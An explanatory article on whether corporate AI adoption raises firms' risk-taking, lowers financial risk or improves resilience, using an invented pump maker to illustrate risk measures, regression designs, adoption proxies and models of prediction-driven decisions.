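# Does AI adoption make companies take more risk, and does it help them withstand shocks?

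## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Companies use artificial intelligence (AI) to forecast demand, predict when machines will break down and screen credit applications, among other tasks. Over the past decade, economists and management researchers have studied whether adopting AI makes a company riskier or safer, and their findings look hard to reconcile. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and corporate risk-taking*, found that Chinese listed companies that adopted AI between 2010 and 2019 took more risk than those that did not. Rech, Musa and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting financial distress in dynamic environments*, report that Liu, Gao and Chen (2025) found that AI adoption lowers a company's financial risk, the risk that it cannot meet its debts. Han, Shen and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence and Firm Resilience*, found that goods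 producers with more AI-related jobs recovered better from natural disasters.

Rech and colleagues discuss all of this in one paragraph of their literature review, where they introduce the finding on risk-taking with the word "paradoxically". It may be less of a paradox than they suggest, because the researchers measured different things and the word "risk" covers more than one of them.

"AI adoption" means a firm's use of AI or its investment in AI. Outsiders can rarely observe either, so researchers rely on proxies such as job postings, employees' CVs, patents and the words in annual reports.

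### Risk chosen, risk borne and recovery

Risk-taking means choosing projects with more uncertain payoffs. A company that drops a dependable product for one that may sell very well or not at all has taken more risk, whatever the outcome. Researchers seldom see which projects managers rejected, so they usually infer risk-taking from how much the company's earnings or stock returns vary.

A firm's risk-bearing capacity, the amount of loss it could absorb, is separate from its risk appetite. Bank risk managers have long distinguished the two. IACPM (2017), an association of credit portfolio managers, defines risk appetite as the amount and types of risk a firm is willing to assume within its risk capacity. The principles of the international Financial Stability Board (FSB) also list capacity and appetite as separate items for a financial institution to consider. The distinction applies fairly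 easily to manufacturers. A manufacturer with little debt and plenty of cash can afford to have a new product fail, but it may not want to launch one.

Financial risk is the risk that a firm will be unable to pay its debts. Researchers measure it with distress scores built from accounting ratios, with leverage (debt as a share of assets), or with estimates of how close a firm is to default. Resilience is how little a firm loses in a shock and how fast and fully it recovers.

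Researchers use "corporate risk" to mean different things. In *企业 AI 人才投入能否降低企业风险？* (roughly, "Can corporate investment in AI talent lower corporate risk?"), Wang (2026) means the risk that a Chinese listed firm enters distress status. Chen and colleagues mean a firm's inclination towards risky investments, so the two findings don't contradict each other.

Marlow Pumps, an invented company, has assets worth 100 million and debts of 50 million. It sells one standard pump, and in a typical year the value of the business rises or falls by about 10 million. The shareholders own the remaining 50 million and absorb the whole swing, so the value of their shares moves by about 20%. When a flood reached the factory, production took thirty days to return to normal.

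Marlow then adopts AI. Its managers use demand forecasts to launch several new pumps with very uncertain sales, and the typical yearly swing in the value of the business grows to 21 million. They also sell new shares and repay 20 million of debt. When another flood comes, they now have software that predicts late deliveries, and the factory is back to normal in ten days.

Three researchers can reach different conclusions about Marlow and all be correct, because they measure different things. One who measures return volatility, the standard deviation of a stock's returns over a period, will classify the company as riskier, since a swing of 21 million on shares worth 70 million is 30%. Another who measures leverage will see it fall from 50% to 30% and call the company safer. A third who measures how long the company took to recover from the flood will call it more resilient.

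Whether a firm's financial risk has fallen depends on the measure used. Leverage is one measure. Another is distance to default, roughly how many standard deviations the firm's value would have to fall before its debts exceeded its assets. Marlow began with a cushion of 50 million and a typical swing of 10 million, which put it five standard deviations from default. Now the cushion is 70 million and the swing is 21 million, a distance of about 3.3. By this measure the company has moved closer to default even though it cut its debt, because the bolder products increased the swing by a larger proportion than the repayment increased the cushion.

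Return volatility has a similar weakness, because it can change even when managers choose the same projects. If Marlow had repaid the debt and stayed with its old pump, the same 10 million swing would have been spread over 70 million of shares, and volatility would have fallen from 20% to about 14%.

### The usual study

Marlow's history cannot show that AI caused any of these changes, because a new finance director might have sold the shares anyway. Researchers therefore compare many companies, and most studies use the same basic design.

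Researchers start with companies listed on a stock exchange and follow them year by year. Economists call such a dataset a panel, and each row describes one company in one year. Listed companies are useful because they publish accounts and annual reports, which researchers can search for signs of AI, and because researchers can calculate volatility from their share prices. However, the results concern large, public firms and may not hold for a family business with forty employees.

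The researchers then fit an equation to the panel, a regression:

Risk(i,t) = a + b × AI(i,t) + c × Controls(i,t) + Industry effect + Firm effect + Year effect + e(i,t)

Here i stands for the firm and t for the year. Risk is the outcome the researchers choose, such as return volatility or leverage, and AI is their proxy for adoption. The controls are other firm traits that might affect the outcome, such as size, profitability and cash flow, each with its own coefficient. The last term, e, is the part of the outcome that the rest of the equation doesn't explain.

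The coefficient of interest, b, is the average difference in the outcome that goes with a one-unit difference in AI adoption, among observations with the same values of the other explanatory variables. If AI is a yes-or-no variable, b is the average gap between adopters and comparable non-adopters. If AI is a count of words in an annual report, usually on a logarithmic scale, b has a different unit, so the two figures are not directly comparable. A positive b means that AI adoption goes with more risk if the outcome is volatility, and with faster recovery if the outcome is speed of recovery.

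The standard deviation measures how far a set of numbers typically lies from its average. Stock returns of −20%, 10% and 40% over three years average 10% and have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. Returns of 10% in all three years have the same average but a standard deviation of zero. Surprisingly good and surprisingly bad years both raise the standard deviation, so a volatile stock does not necessarily lose money. Researchers also use the standard deviation to express the size of b. They report how much the outcome changes when AI adoption rises by one standard deviation, which is easier to interpret than a rise of one unit on a logarithmic scale.

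Even if AI had no connection with risk, b would usually come out slightly above or below zero in any given sample, by chance. An estimate of b is statistically significant at the 5% level if chance alone would produce one at least that far from zero in fewer than 5% of samples. In a panel with many thousands of rows, even a very small b can be significant, so a significant effect may still be too small to matter to a manager or an investor.

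### Getting closer to cause and effect

If companies that adopt AI turn out to be more volatile, AI may have made them so, or companies that already take more risk may be more likely to adopt it. The methods below are meant to distinguish these two explanations, but each relies on an assumption that can be wrong.

Fixed effects are the industry, firm and year terms in the equation. A year effect removes whatever hit all companies in the same year, such as a market crash, and an industry effect removes lasting differences between industries, such as software and mining. A firm effect removes every stable trait of a company, so b is estimated from changes within the same firm over time. If Marlow's founders have always liked both new technology and risk, a firm effect removes the influence of that preference. Firm effects make industry effects redundant for a company that never changes industry,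 and researchers often include only one of the two. Which one they include affects how to read the results, and the main regressions of Chen and colleagues have industry and year effects but no firm effects. Comparing changes over a long period also removes stable traits. *Artificial Intelligence and Firms’ Systematic Risk* (Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, 2023) does this for US public firms between 2010 and 2018.

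In matching, researchers pair each adopter with a non-adopter that has similar size, debt, profit and other traits, and drop firms that have no good match. A common version first estimates each firm's probability of adopting AI from those traits, then pairs firms with similar probabilities. Matching accounts only for differences that researchers can observe.

An instrument is a variable that shifts AI adoption and is assumed to affect the outcome only through that adoption. Han and colleagues built one from each firm's initial mix of tasks and the later growth of AI in those tasks among its peers. A firm does not choose what its peers do, so adoption that follows from their behaviour should depend less on the firm's own circumstances.

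Difference-in-differences compares the change in an outcome among firms that adopted AI with the change over the same years among firms that did not. If volatility rose by five points among adopters and by three among the rest, the estimated effect of AI is two points. This estimate is right only if volatility would have changed by the same amount in both groups without AI. *The sustainability payoff of AI* (Jian, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to estimate AI's effect on the productivity of Chinese listed firms.

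A moderator is a condition that makes an effect stronger or weaker. To test for a moderator, researchers multiply it by the AI variable, add the product to the equation and look at the product's coefficient. A mediator is a step through which the effect is said to occur, with AI changing the mediator and the mediator changing the outcome.

The same variable can be a moderator in one study and a mediator in another. A firm faces a financing constraint when outside funds are more expensive or harder to get than its own, which can stop good projects. Chen and colleagues treat this constraint as a moderator, since they expected AI to increase risk-taking more in firms that struggle to raise money. Liu, Gao and Chen treat it as a mediator, arguing that AI eases the constraint and that easier financing lowers financial risk. Financing constraints matter in both papers, but the papers make different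 claims about how companies work.

### Why "prediction technology" does not settle the matter

Economists usually describe the AI that companies adopted in the 2010s as a tool for prediction. Most of the advances of that period came from machine learning, and Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) argue in *Artificial Intelligence* that machine learning improved one aspect of intelligence, prediction. They define prediction as using existing data to fill in missing information, which is broader than forecasting the future. A system makes a prediction in this sense when it estimates whether brain tissue contains cancer cells, or which party to a lease must pay for repairs. The description fits less well for the generative systems that spread later, which write text and code, but many of the samples in this literature end before those systems arrived.

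Prediction is only one part of a decision. Agrawal and colleagues add data, the ability to act and the judgment to weigh the possible payoffs. People may decide differently when predictions improve, so better predictions don't necessarily reduce risk, even if they reduce uncertainty.

Suppose Marlow must choose each year between its standard pump and a new design that earns more if customers want it and less if they do not. With no idea of demand, the managers stay with the standard pump. With a reliable forecast, they launch the new design in the years when demand is there. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018), in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, describe a similar case, in which a decision-maker who always picks the safe action under uncertainty picks the risky one half the time once the facts are certain. They conclude that prediction allows people to take riskier decisions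 and could also increase the variance of outcomes. Whether Marlow is then taking more risk is debatable, because it launches more new designs but knows more about how they will sell.

The same forecasts could also make firms more cautious. Managers who see a downturn coming can cut production early, so Babina and colleagues accept that AI might make a firm's stock less sensitive to the market as a whole. They also give reasons to expect the opposite, including that many firms may come to depend on the same datasets and similar models. They therefore call the relationship ambiguous before testing it.

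It is unclear whether AI helps firms during disasters. Han and colleagues note that flexible models that learn from examples should help most when much is uncertain, and they describe firms that use AI to predict late deliveries and plan around them. But these models depend on data, which may be noisy, incomplete or missing in a crisis. A model trained on ordinary years may also have little relevant data to draw on during a flood.

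## What counts as AI adoption, and how studies measure it

The coefficient b in the usual regression depends on how researchers decide which companies use AI. Suppose Marlow Pumps bought its forecasting software from a supplier, hired no AI specialists, filed no AI patents and mentioned AI once in its annual report. A researcher who counts mentions of AI in annual reports would record a little AI use at Marlow, while one who counts AI specialists would record none. The company would count as a user in a government survey if it had used the software to make forecasts in the past two weeks.

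Researchers also use different definitions of AI. *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation* (Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, 2024) uses a 2019 definition from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, under which an AI system makes predictions, recommendations or decisions. *Artificial intelligence adoption and corporate ESG performance* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the updated version, which adds "content" to that list and so includes chatbots and image generators. The second paper also counts a firm as having adopted AI only if it has built AI into routines such as planning or monitoring. An employee using a chatbot to draft emails would not meet that standard.

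### Counting words in annual reports

The cheapest proxy is a count of AI words in annual reports. Chen and colleagues searched the reports of Chinese listed firms for 15 terms and built two variables. The first is a yes-or-no variable, which they set by reading the reports. The second is meant to measure the depth of adoption:

AI = ln(1 + mentions)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the formula adds 1 because zero has no logarithm. A report with no mentions scores 0, one mention gives 0.69, ten give 2.40 and a hundred give 4.62. Each further mention adds less than the one before, so the eleventh adds 0.09 and the hundred-and-first adds 0.01. This is reasonable if the first mention reveals more about a company than the hundredth, but the first may be a passing remark, and it adds about eight times as much as the eleventh. In Chen and colleagues' sample, the highest score was 4.81, or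 about 122 mentions, and at least half of the observations scored zero.

The formula also affects how to read b, because a one-unit rise in this variable means multiplying "mentions plus one" by about 2.7, which takes a company from 10 mentions to about 29.

The list of terms includes "identity verification" and "business intelligence", neither of which requires software that learns from data. A website that asks for a password is verifying identity, and business intelligence often means a dashboard of last month's sales. Marlow could therefore score 0.69 by reporting that it had bought a dashboard. The list also lacks "computer vision" and "neural network", so a factory that inspects its products with cameras could score zero. Reading the reports should have removed some of these errors from the yes-or-no variable, but not from the depth variable, which is a tally of keywords.

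Other researchers build their word lists differently. In a post on Oxford Law Blogs (2024), one team describes starting with the phrase "artificial intelligence" in US annual reports and adding terms found alongside it. Counting words from a better list would still miss context. A warning that competitors may use AI adds as much to the count as a description of the firm's own system, and AI words in one part of a report can predict more distress while those in another part predict less. Firms can also raise their counts by claiming more AI than they have. This practice, called AI washing, may affect what they pay to borrow.

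### Looking for AI specialists

Babina and colleagues argue that any fixed list will label some people wrongly and miss new skills, so they let job advertisements determine which skills belong to AI. They used 180 million US job postings from 2007 and 2010–2018, which name about 15,000 different skills, and scored each skill:

AI-relatedness of a skill = postings that require it and also name a core AI skill ÷ all postings that require it

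The core skills are machine learning, natural language processing, computer vision and artificial intelligence. Each skill's score is the share of postings listing it that also list a core skill. Tensorflow, a software library for machine learning, scores 0.9, while Microsoft Office scores 0.003. A posting counts as an AI job if the average score of all the skills it lists is above 0.1. A posting that lists Tensorflow and Microsoft Office averages 0.45 and qualifies, but one that lists Tensorflow and nine skills with scores like Microsoft Office's averages 0.093 and does not.

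A job posting shows that a company wants an AI specialist, but the job may go unfilled. Babina and colleagues therefore looked for the highest-scoring skills in about 535 million CVs from around the world. They count a worker as AI-skilled if one of these skills appears in the job title or description, or in a patent, publication or award from the person's time in that job. They measure a firm's AI investment as the share of its employees who are AI-skilled.

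The CVs cover about 64% of the US workforce as of 2018 and slightly overrepresent highly skilled people. People are slow to update their CVs, so the researchers stopped at 2018 even though they had data up to July 2021. The measures from job postings and CVs correlate highly despite coming from separate sources, which gives some support to both.

Their main weakness is that they can miss companies like Marlow, which buy AI from someone else. Babina and colleagues added purchased AI software to their measure as a check, and the results hardly changed. But that check covers the 2010s, and a company can now subscribe to a capable language model without hiring anyone who knows TensorFlow.

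### Patents and robots

Researchers identify companies that invent AI by searching patent records for AI terms or technical classes and counting each firm's filings. Because an applicant has to describe the invention in detail, a patent count is harder to inflate than a word count. But most companies that use AI did not invent it. A retailer may run another company's AI software in every shop and hold no AI patents. Babina and colleagues draw the same distinction, contrasting their broad sample of AI-using firms with earlier work on AI-inventing ones.

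Robot density is the number of industrial robots per worker, usually reported for whole industries. Researchers who want a figure for each firm have to assume how an industry's robots are divided among its companies. Shen and colleagues report that much of the earlier work on AI and sustainability used data on robots or general digitalisation because better data did not exist.

Many industrial robots repeat a programmed movement without learning. Babina and colleagues treat them as a separate technology that depends mainly on capital, whereas AI depends mainly on expertise. Their measure of AI does include some newer machines, such as vision-guided robots. Their results for AI stay the same when they control for investment in robotics. Findings about robot density are therefore evidence about automation, but only weak evidence about AI.

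### Grading reports with a language model

A language model can take account of the sentence around a keyword. In *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026) used one to grade AI adoption by companies in the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US firms, for each year from 2016 to 2025. They extracted every paragraph with an AI keyword from a company's 10-K, the annual report that listed US firms must file. They then gave GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, these paragraphs and descriptions of five levels of adoption, and asked it for a single score.

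| Score | What the filing describes | Firms in 2022 | Firms in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No AI use by the firm itself | 65.0% | 18.1% |
| 2 | Exploring AI or preparing for it | 8.2% | 15.3% |
| 3 | AI in specific products or processes | 21.9% | 45.2% |
| 4 | AI in production, with expected financial results | 1.8% | 10.0% |
| 5 | AI at the core of strategy and operations | 3.1% | 11.4% |

Yu and colleagues label the lowest score "No Mention", but that score also covers firms that mention AI only as a risk or an industry trend. The insurer Everest received this score (1) for 2024 after writing that technologies such as AI would probably make regulation more costly to comply with. So the share of firms that never mentioned AI in 2025 is at most 18.1%, and probably lower.

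The scores' industry averages agree fairly well with other evidence. Their correlation is 0.76 with a US Census Bureau survey and 0.87 with 2025 payment records from Ramp, a corporate card provider. These correlations show that the scores separate software firms from utilities, but they are much weaker evidence that the scores rank two utilities correctly. A regression with industry effects relies on such comparisons between firms in the same industry.

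Some scores look wrong. Caterpillar, which makes construction machinery, scores 1 in all ten years, yet Babina and colleagues describe it using AI for "smart" machines and inventory management. Netflix, known for its automated recommendations, also scores 1 throughout. US law forbids materially false statements in a 10-K, which should limit exaggeration, but a company may still leave out AI that it considers routine or secret.

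Visa scores 4 in 2020, 1 in 2021 and 2022, and 5 in 2024. These swings probably come from the wording of its filings or from the grading, rather than from Visa abandoning AI for two years. They are especially harmful in a regression with firm effects, which uses only changes within each company. Random errors in the AI variable tend to pull b towards zero.

In their preferred regressions, which include firm effects, Yu and colleagues found no significant link between adoption and either capital spending or productivity, measured as revenue per employee. Errors in the scores may have hidden a real relationship. However, outside the technology sector, revenue per employee was about 4% lower at scores 2 and 3 than at score 1, a statistically significant difference. At scores 4 and 5, it was not significantly different from score 1. Babina and colleagues, using CVs to measure adoption over an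 earlier period, also found no link between AI and sales per worker.

Most companies rent AI through cloud services and record the fees as operating expenses, which explains the result for capital spending. Capital spending would therefore be a poor proxy for adoption, except at the few technology giants that build their own data centres.

Shen and colleagues studied Chinese listed firms' environmental, social and governance ratings between 2009 and 2022. To separate AI in use from talk about AI, they labelled more than 38,000 sentences from annual reports by hand. The label "Applied" means that the firm already uses the technology, "Planned" covers intentions, and "General Mention" covers definitions and industry trends. They trained Qwen2.5-72B, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on these labels. In a test on 500 ambiguous sentences, it identified applied AI more precisely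 than the models they compared it with.

This fixes much of what is wrong with a keyword count, since a company no longer counts as an adopter just because it plans to introduce machine learning next year. But one "Applied" sentence in a year's report is still enough to make it one. Under that rule, Shen and colleagues count 69% of all their observations as adoption, and more than 80% of firms in 2022. Chen and colleagues classed 15.7% of their observations as adopters, with the share rising from 1.5% in 2010 to 36% in 2019. Shen and colleagues' sample ends three years later, which explains part of the gap, but a difference this large probably also reflects the one-sentence rule.

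Small labeling errors add up under this rule. If a report contains 20 sentences about technology and the model wrongly labels 5% of such sentences "Applied", a firm with no AI has about a 64% chance of counting as an adopter, assuming the errors are independent (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64). Shen and colleagues call their indicator conservative, which is hard to reconcile with an adoption rate of 69%. They also built a second measure, the number of "Applied" sentences divided by the length of the report, which a single error affects less.

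### Adoption since ChatGPT

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, more companies began to use AI and many more began to write about it. *AI Disclosure Dynamics in Large Global Corporations*, which covers 300 of the world's largest companies, reports that AI disclosure grew slowly from 2020 to 2022 and rapidly from 2023, largely because of generative AI.

The main official figures for the United States come from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which asks businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. The share that said yes was 3.7% in September 2023 (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*) and 24.6% in the survey covering 21 September to 4 October 2026 (Kent Applied, *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*).

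Part of that rise comes from a change in the question. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked about AI in "producing goods or services", and since then it has asked about AI in "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). The measured rate jumped from about 10% to about 18%. The wording changed again on 19 October 2026, when an executive order led the Bureau to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI" instead of AI. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) describes both changes and reports that, in the last figures before the second, 40.7% of businesses with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 23.3% of those with one to four.

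Other sources give much higher rates. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* and found that 69% of firms use AI. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of Ramp's business customers were paying for an AI product by September 2026, but these businesses may not be typical.

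The adoption rate also depends on how a study weights firms. The Census rate counts a shop with three employees the same as a carmaker. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, puts adoption around the end of 2025 at 18% of firms, but at 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees.

As AI spreads, yes-or-no adoption variables become less useful for research on large companies. If a share p of firms are adopters, the variance of such a variable is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when half of the firms have adopted, 0.16 at 80% and about 0.05 at 95%. With less variation, researchers estimate b less precisely. The remaining non-adopters also become an unusual comparison group. In the 2025 scores of Yu and colleagues, 55% of energy companies and 48% of utilities are at level 1, but no software company is. Older samples, such as that of Chen and colleagues, have less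 of this problem because adopters were still a minority.

Word counts still vary among large firms, but more of the variation now reflects how much a company chooses to write about AI. Measures of intensity remain more useful. The share of AI-skilled employees can still distinguish companies that build AI from those that rent it. The five-level grades still vary across firms in most industries, though half of the technology companies now score 5. For companies that rent AI, how much they spend on it would be more informative than whether they use it. Yotzov and colleagues found that more than two thirds of executives use AI regularly, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

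## Why better prediction can make a firm take more risk or less

Chen and colleagues found that firms that adopted AI took more risk, which they attribute to better forecasts. In their account, managers turn down risky projects that would be profitable on average because they can't tell how these will turn out, and a failure would damage their reputation, career and pay. AI improves their forecasts, so they are less uncertain and more willing to accept risky projects.

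Every step in this argument is open to dispute. Even if they all hold, the conclusion follows only for companies that were cautious to begin with.

### The safe action and the risky action

In their 2018 model, Agrawal and colleagues compare a safe action, which pays S, with a risky one, which pays R in good conditions and r in bad conditions. R is larger than S, and S is larger than r. Good and bad conditions are equally likely. The model also assumes that

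½(R + r) < S

so the risky action pays less on average, and a decision-maker without a forecast always plays safe. A prediction technology then reveals the true conditions with probability e. If they are good, the decision-maker takes the risky action. In every other case the safe action remains the better choice. The average payoff becomes

S + (e/2)(R − S)

As the technology improves, e rises, and the firm takes the risky action more often and earns a higher average payoff. The variance of the payoff rises from zero to (e/2)(1 − e/2)(R − S)². All of this variance comes from payoffs above S, because no one in this version acts on a mistaken forecast and receives r. A researcher who measures risk by the standard deviation of payoffs would still count this as risk-taking, though it is an unusual kind because the payoff never falls below S.

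If forecasts can be wrong, a firm that acts on them can make a loss. Agrawal and colleagues model this by assuming that a favourable prediction is correct with probability a, which is high enough that acting on it is still worthwhile on average.

Whether better prediction increases or reduces risk-taking depends on the assumption about average payoffs. If the risky action paid more on average than the safe one, a decision-maker who cared only about the average would always take it without a forecast. A forecast could then only reduce how often they took it.

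### One forecast, two effects

Suppose Marlow's new pump earns 40 million with probability 0.4 and loses 20 million otherwise, so it earns 4 million on average. The standard pump always earns 10 million, and nothing else affects the company's results. Managers who care only about the average choose the standard pump every year, so the standard deviation of the payoff is zero.

They then buy forecasts that are right 80% of the time. The forecast is favourable in 44% of years, made up of 32% in which the new pump would succeed (0.4 × 0.8) and 12% in which it would fail (0.6 × 0.2). After a favourable forecast, the chance of success is 0.32/0.44, or 73%, and the new pump earns 23.6 million on average. After an unfavourable one, the chance is 14% and the new pump loses 11.4 million on average. Marlow therefore launches the new pump only after a favourable forecast, which is in 44% of years, and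 Marlow's average payoff is 0.32 × 40 − 0.12 × 20 + 0.56 × 10 = 16 million.

If the standard pump instead earns only 2 million, Marlow launches the new pump every year when it has no forecast, but only in the same 44% of years as before when it has one.

| Standard pump earns | Forecast | Average payoff | Standard deviation | Chance of a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | None | 10 million | 0 | 0% |
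| 10 million | Right 80% of the time | 16 million | 19 million | 12% |
| 10 million | Always right | 22 million | 15 million | 0% |
| 2 million | None | 4 million | 29 million | 60% |
| 2 million | Right 80% of the time | 11.5 million | 21 million | 12% |
| 2 million | Always right | 17.2 million | 19 million | 0% |

The same forecast raises volatility if Marlow would otherwise have chosen the standard pump and lowers it if Marlow would otherwise have chosen the new one. When the standard pump earns 10 million, forecasts that are right 60% of the time or less change nothing, because even a favourable one doesn't make the new pump the better choice. Just above 60%, the standard deviation of earnings jumps from zero to about 21 million. It then falls as accuracy improves, reaching 15 million when the forecasts are always right. So a cautious company may become more volatile when it adopts its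 first useful forecasting tool and less volatile when it upgrades to a more accurate one.

### Are managers too cautious?

When the standard pump earns 10 million, Marlow is sensible to be cautious without a forecast, and its shareholders would want it to be. Chen and colleagues are describing a different case, in which managers reject risky projects that shareholders would want. *CEO compensation incentives and playing it safe* (Carline, Pryshchepa and Wang, 2023) gives the standard reasons. A manager's job, and often much of their wealth, depends on one company, whereas shareholders can spread their money over many.

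Such a manager might refuse the new pump even when the standard one earns only 2 million, because 60% of launches fail. With the forecast, only 27% fail, which may persuade the manager to launch. Volatility would then rise from zero to 21 million, whereas it would fall from 29 million to 21 million under a manager who would have launched without the forecast. Career fears therefore cause better forecasts to increase risk at more companies.

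There is decent evidence that many managers are too cautious. McKinsey's *Overcoming a bias against risk* describes a test of 1,500 executives from 90 countries, who were as averse to risk in small investments as in large ones. That is hard to justify, since a large company can absorb a small loss. Most respondents would accept only a 1–20% risk of loss on an investment that could lose $100 million or gain $400 million, although McKinsey calculates that it was worth making up to a risk of 75%.

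Gormley and Matsa (2016) found in *Playing it safe?* that after antitakeover laws made managers harder to remove, the managers took actions that reduced their firms' volatility and risk of distress but destroyed value, such as buying companies in other lines of business. Fear of losing their jobs cannot fully explain managers' caution, because these managers became more cautious when their jobs were safer.

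However, some managers are overconfident. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (2024) cites a survey by Ben-David, Graham and Harvey in which finance chiefs gave ranges meant to have an 80% chance of containing the stock market's return. The actual return fell inside them only 36% of the time. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, gave much better calibrated ranges for stock returns than the executives did. Managers who are this overconfident about their own products would learn from a well-calibrated forecast that they face more uncertainty than they thought, and might take less risk.

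### Better forecasts and misplaced trust

*Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Accounting and Management Earnings Forecast*, by Li, Ma and colleagues, provides the most direct evidence that AI improves companies' forecasts. They found that managers forecast their company's earnings more accurately after it hired accountants with AI skills. Errors due to economic uncertainty shrank, but deliberate bias did not, so a manager who wants a favourable forecast for a pet project can presumably still produce one.

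Language models can also predict the effects of a decision, which is closer to what a manager choosing between projects needs. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026), language models predicted the results of economic studies from plans the researchers had written in advance. The models' errors were small, and the ranges they predicted contained the true result about as often as they should.

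In *RehearsalBench*, Siddiqui and Perera (2026) asked ten language models to forecast the effects of changes at simulated bank call centres. On average, every model predicted the direction of each effect correctly, but all of them overstated the size of several. They predicted that an AI voice agent would generate about five times as many extra repeat calls as it did in the simulation. That error would make a manager too cautious when weighing the agent's benefits against its drawbacks. Companies also make the opposite mistake without a model's help. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that a voice bot would replace 45 customer-service jobs, and in August it admitted that it still needed them.

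Better tools do not always improve people's forecasts. *AI-powered Analysts* reports that stock analysts forecast earnings more accurately at brokerages that had invested more in AI. But Xue, Zhang and Zhu (2025), in *Generative AI for Analysts*, found that relative accuracy fell in reports citing the data provider FactSet after it added a generative AI platform in December 2023. The reports drew on 26% more distinct sources. The fall was concentrated among analysts with heavy workloads, such as those revising forecasts for several firms on the same day. A machine-learning model given the same information did not become less accurate, which suggests that the analysts had more material than they could take in. Xue and colleagues could see which reports cited FactSet but not who had used the AI.

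Prediction is harder in new conditions. Li, Shen and colleagues (2024) found in *The Promise and Peril of Generative AI* that the quality of GPT's numerical reasoning about earnings varied substantially from one context to another. Agrawal and colleagues write that a machine may never see enough rare events to learn to predict them. Launching a product unlike anything sold before is close to being a rare event.

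Suppose Marlow's market changes and its forecasts are now right only half the time, but the managers still trust them. If the standard pump earns 10 million, Marlow launches the new pump in half of all years. It loses money in 30% of all years and earns 7 million on average, less than if it had never bought the forecasts. The standard deviation is 21 million, close to the 19 million it had when the forecasts were good, so a researcher who looked only at volatility could hardly tell the two situations apart.

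Using AI can also make managers more confident while making their forecasts worse. *Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025) reports an experiment in which nearly 300 managers and executives forecast Nvidia's share price. Those who consulted ChatGPT became more optimistic and overconfident, and their forecasts got worse. Those who discussed the question with peers became more conservative and forecast better. The experiment covered only one share price, but it matters here because Chen and colleagues report that AI affects risk-taking by lowering firms' perception of risk. Managers would perceive less risk whether they were overconfident or well informed.

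Lower uncertainty may also explain less of the increase in risk-taking than Chen and colleagues suggest. After a favourable forecast, the standard deviation of the new pump's payoff is about 27 million, only slightly below the 29 million without a forecast, but the average payoff is almost 24 million instead of 4 million. Marlow takes the risk mainly because it can use the forecast to identify the years when the risk is worth taking.

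### Judgment and buffers

A demand forecast covers only part of what determines a product's earnings. Agrawal and colleagues define "judgment" as the ability to spot hidden opportunities and costs that change a payoff. If the new pump needed 35 million of repairs under warranty, a success would bring in 5 million instead of 40 million, and the standard pump, which earns 10 million, would be the better choice. In their model, better prediction makes it more valuable to spot hidden costs and less valuable to spot hidden opportunities, because the forecast already makes managers more likely to take the risky action.

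Judgment takes effort, and managers have limited attention. A companion paper, *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity*, finds that prediction and judgment complement each other only if judgment is not too difficult. In the 2018 model, managers concentrate on the decisions where judgment matters most and follow the machine's prediction in the rest. In some of those, judgment would have revealed a hidden cost and led them to choose the safer action. AI can therefore increase risk even if managers are no more willing to take risks than before.

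Better forecasts also affect the buffers companies keep against bad luck. In *Prediction Machines, Insurance, and Protection* (2022), Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb start from a firm that has no forecast and follows a rule, which means doing the same thing in all conditions. The firm can spend money on what they call protection, which makes bad conditions less likely, or on insurance, which reduces the damage if those conditions occur. Spare inventory is insurance in this sense.

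A firm that switches from the rule to acting on forecasts cuts its protection. Whether it also cuts its insurance, here inventory, depends on how accurate the forecasts are. Suppose the rule is right 70% of the time, and protection raises that to 75%. If the forecasts are right 90% of the time, the firm needs less inventory. At 73%, it may still switch to save the cost of protection, but it needs more inventory to cover its mistakes. A firm that has already paid for its protection switches only if the forecasts beat 75%, so its buffers shrink when it does. That saves money in ordinary years but leaves the firm less able to absorb a loss that no one predicted. When one kind of mistake would be disastrous, in the model the firm does better to keep the rule, so AI may change a firm's riskiest decisions last.

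### What investors know

Begenau, Farboodi and Veldkamp (2018) argue in *Big Data in Finance and the Growth of Large Firms* that when investors process data, the cost of capital falls, mostly for large firms. They define the cost of capital as the gap between a share's expected payout and its expected price, which investors demand as compensation for uncertainty.

In the model, investors have limited computing power and choose which firms to analyse. They combine their existing beliefs with what they learn from prices and data. The precision of each source, defined as one divided by its variance, adds to the total. Suppose an investor's uncertainty about a payout has a standard deviation of 10, or a variance of 100. If new data are as precise as the investor's existing beliefs, total precision doubles and the variance falls to 50, a standard deviation of about 7. The compensation for risk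 is proportional to this variance, so it also halves. The payout varies as much as before, but investors can predict it better.

Large firms benefit more because they have longer histories and more activity to analyse. They also make up more of investors' portfolios, so information about them is worth more. Investors want extra compensation for holding a lot of one firm's risk, but in the model's simulation the benefit of data is larger at first. The large firm's cost of capital falls from around 50% of earnings per share to close to 1%. The small firm benefits later, once it has built up a history. These figures illustrate the mechanism and aren't estimates for real companies, because Begenau and colleagues chose the limits on data so that the mechanism could have an effect.

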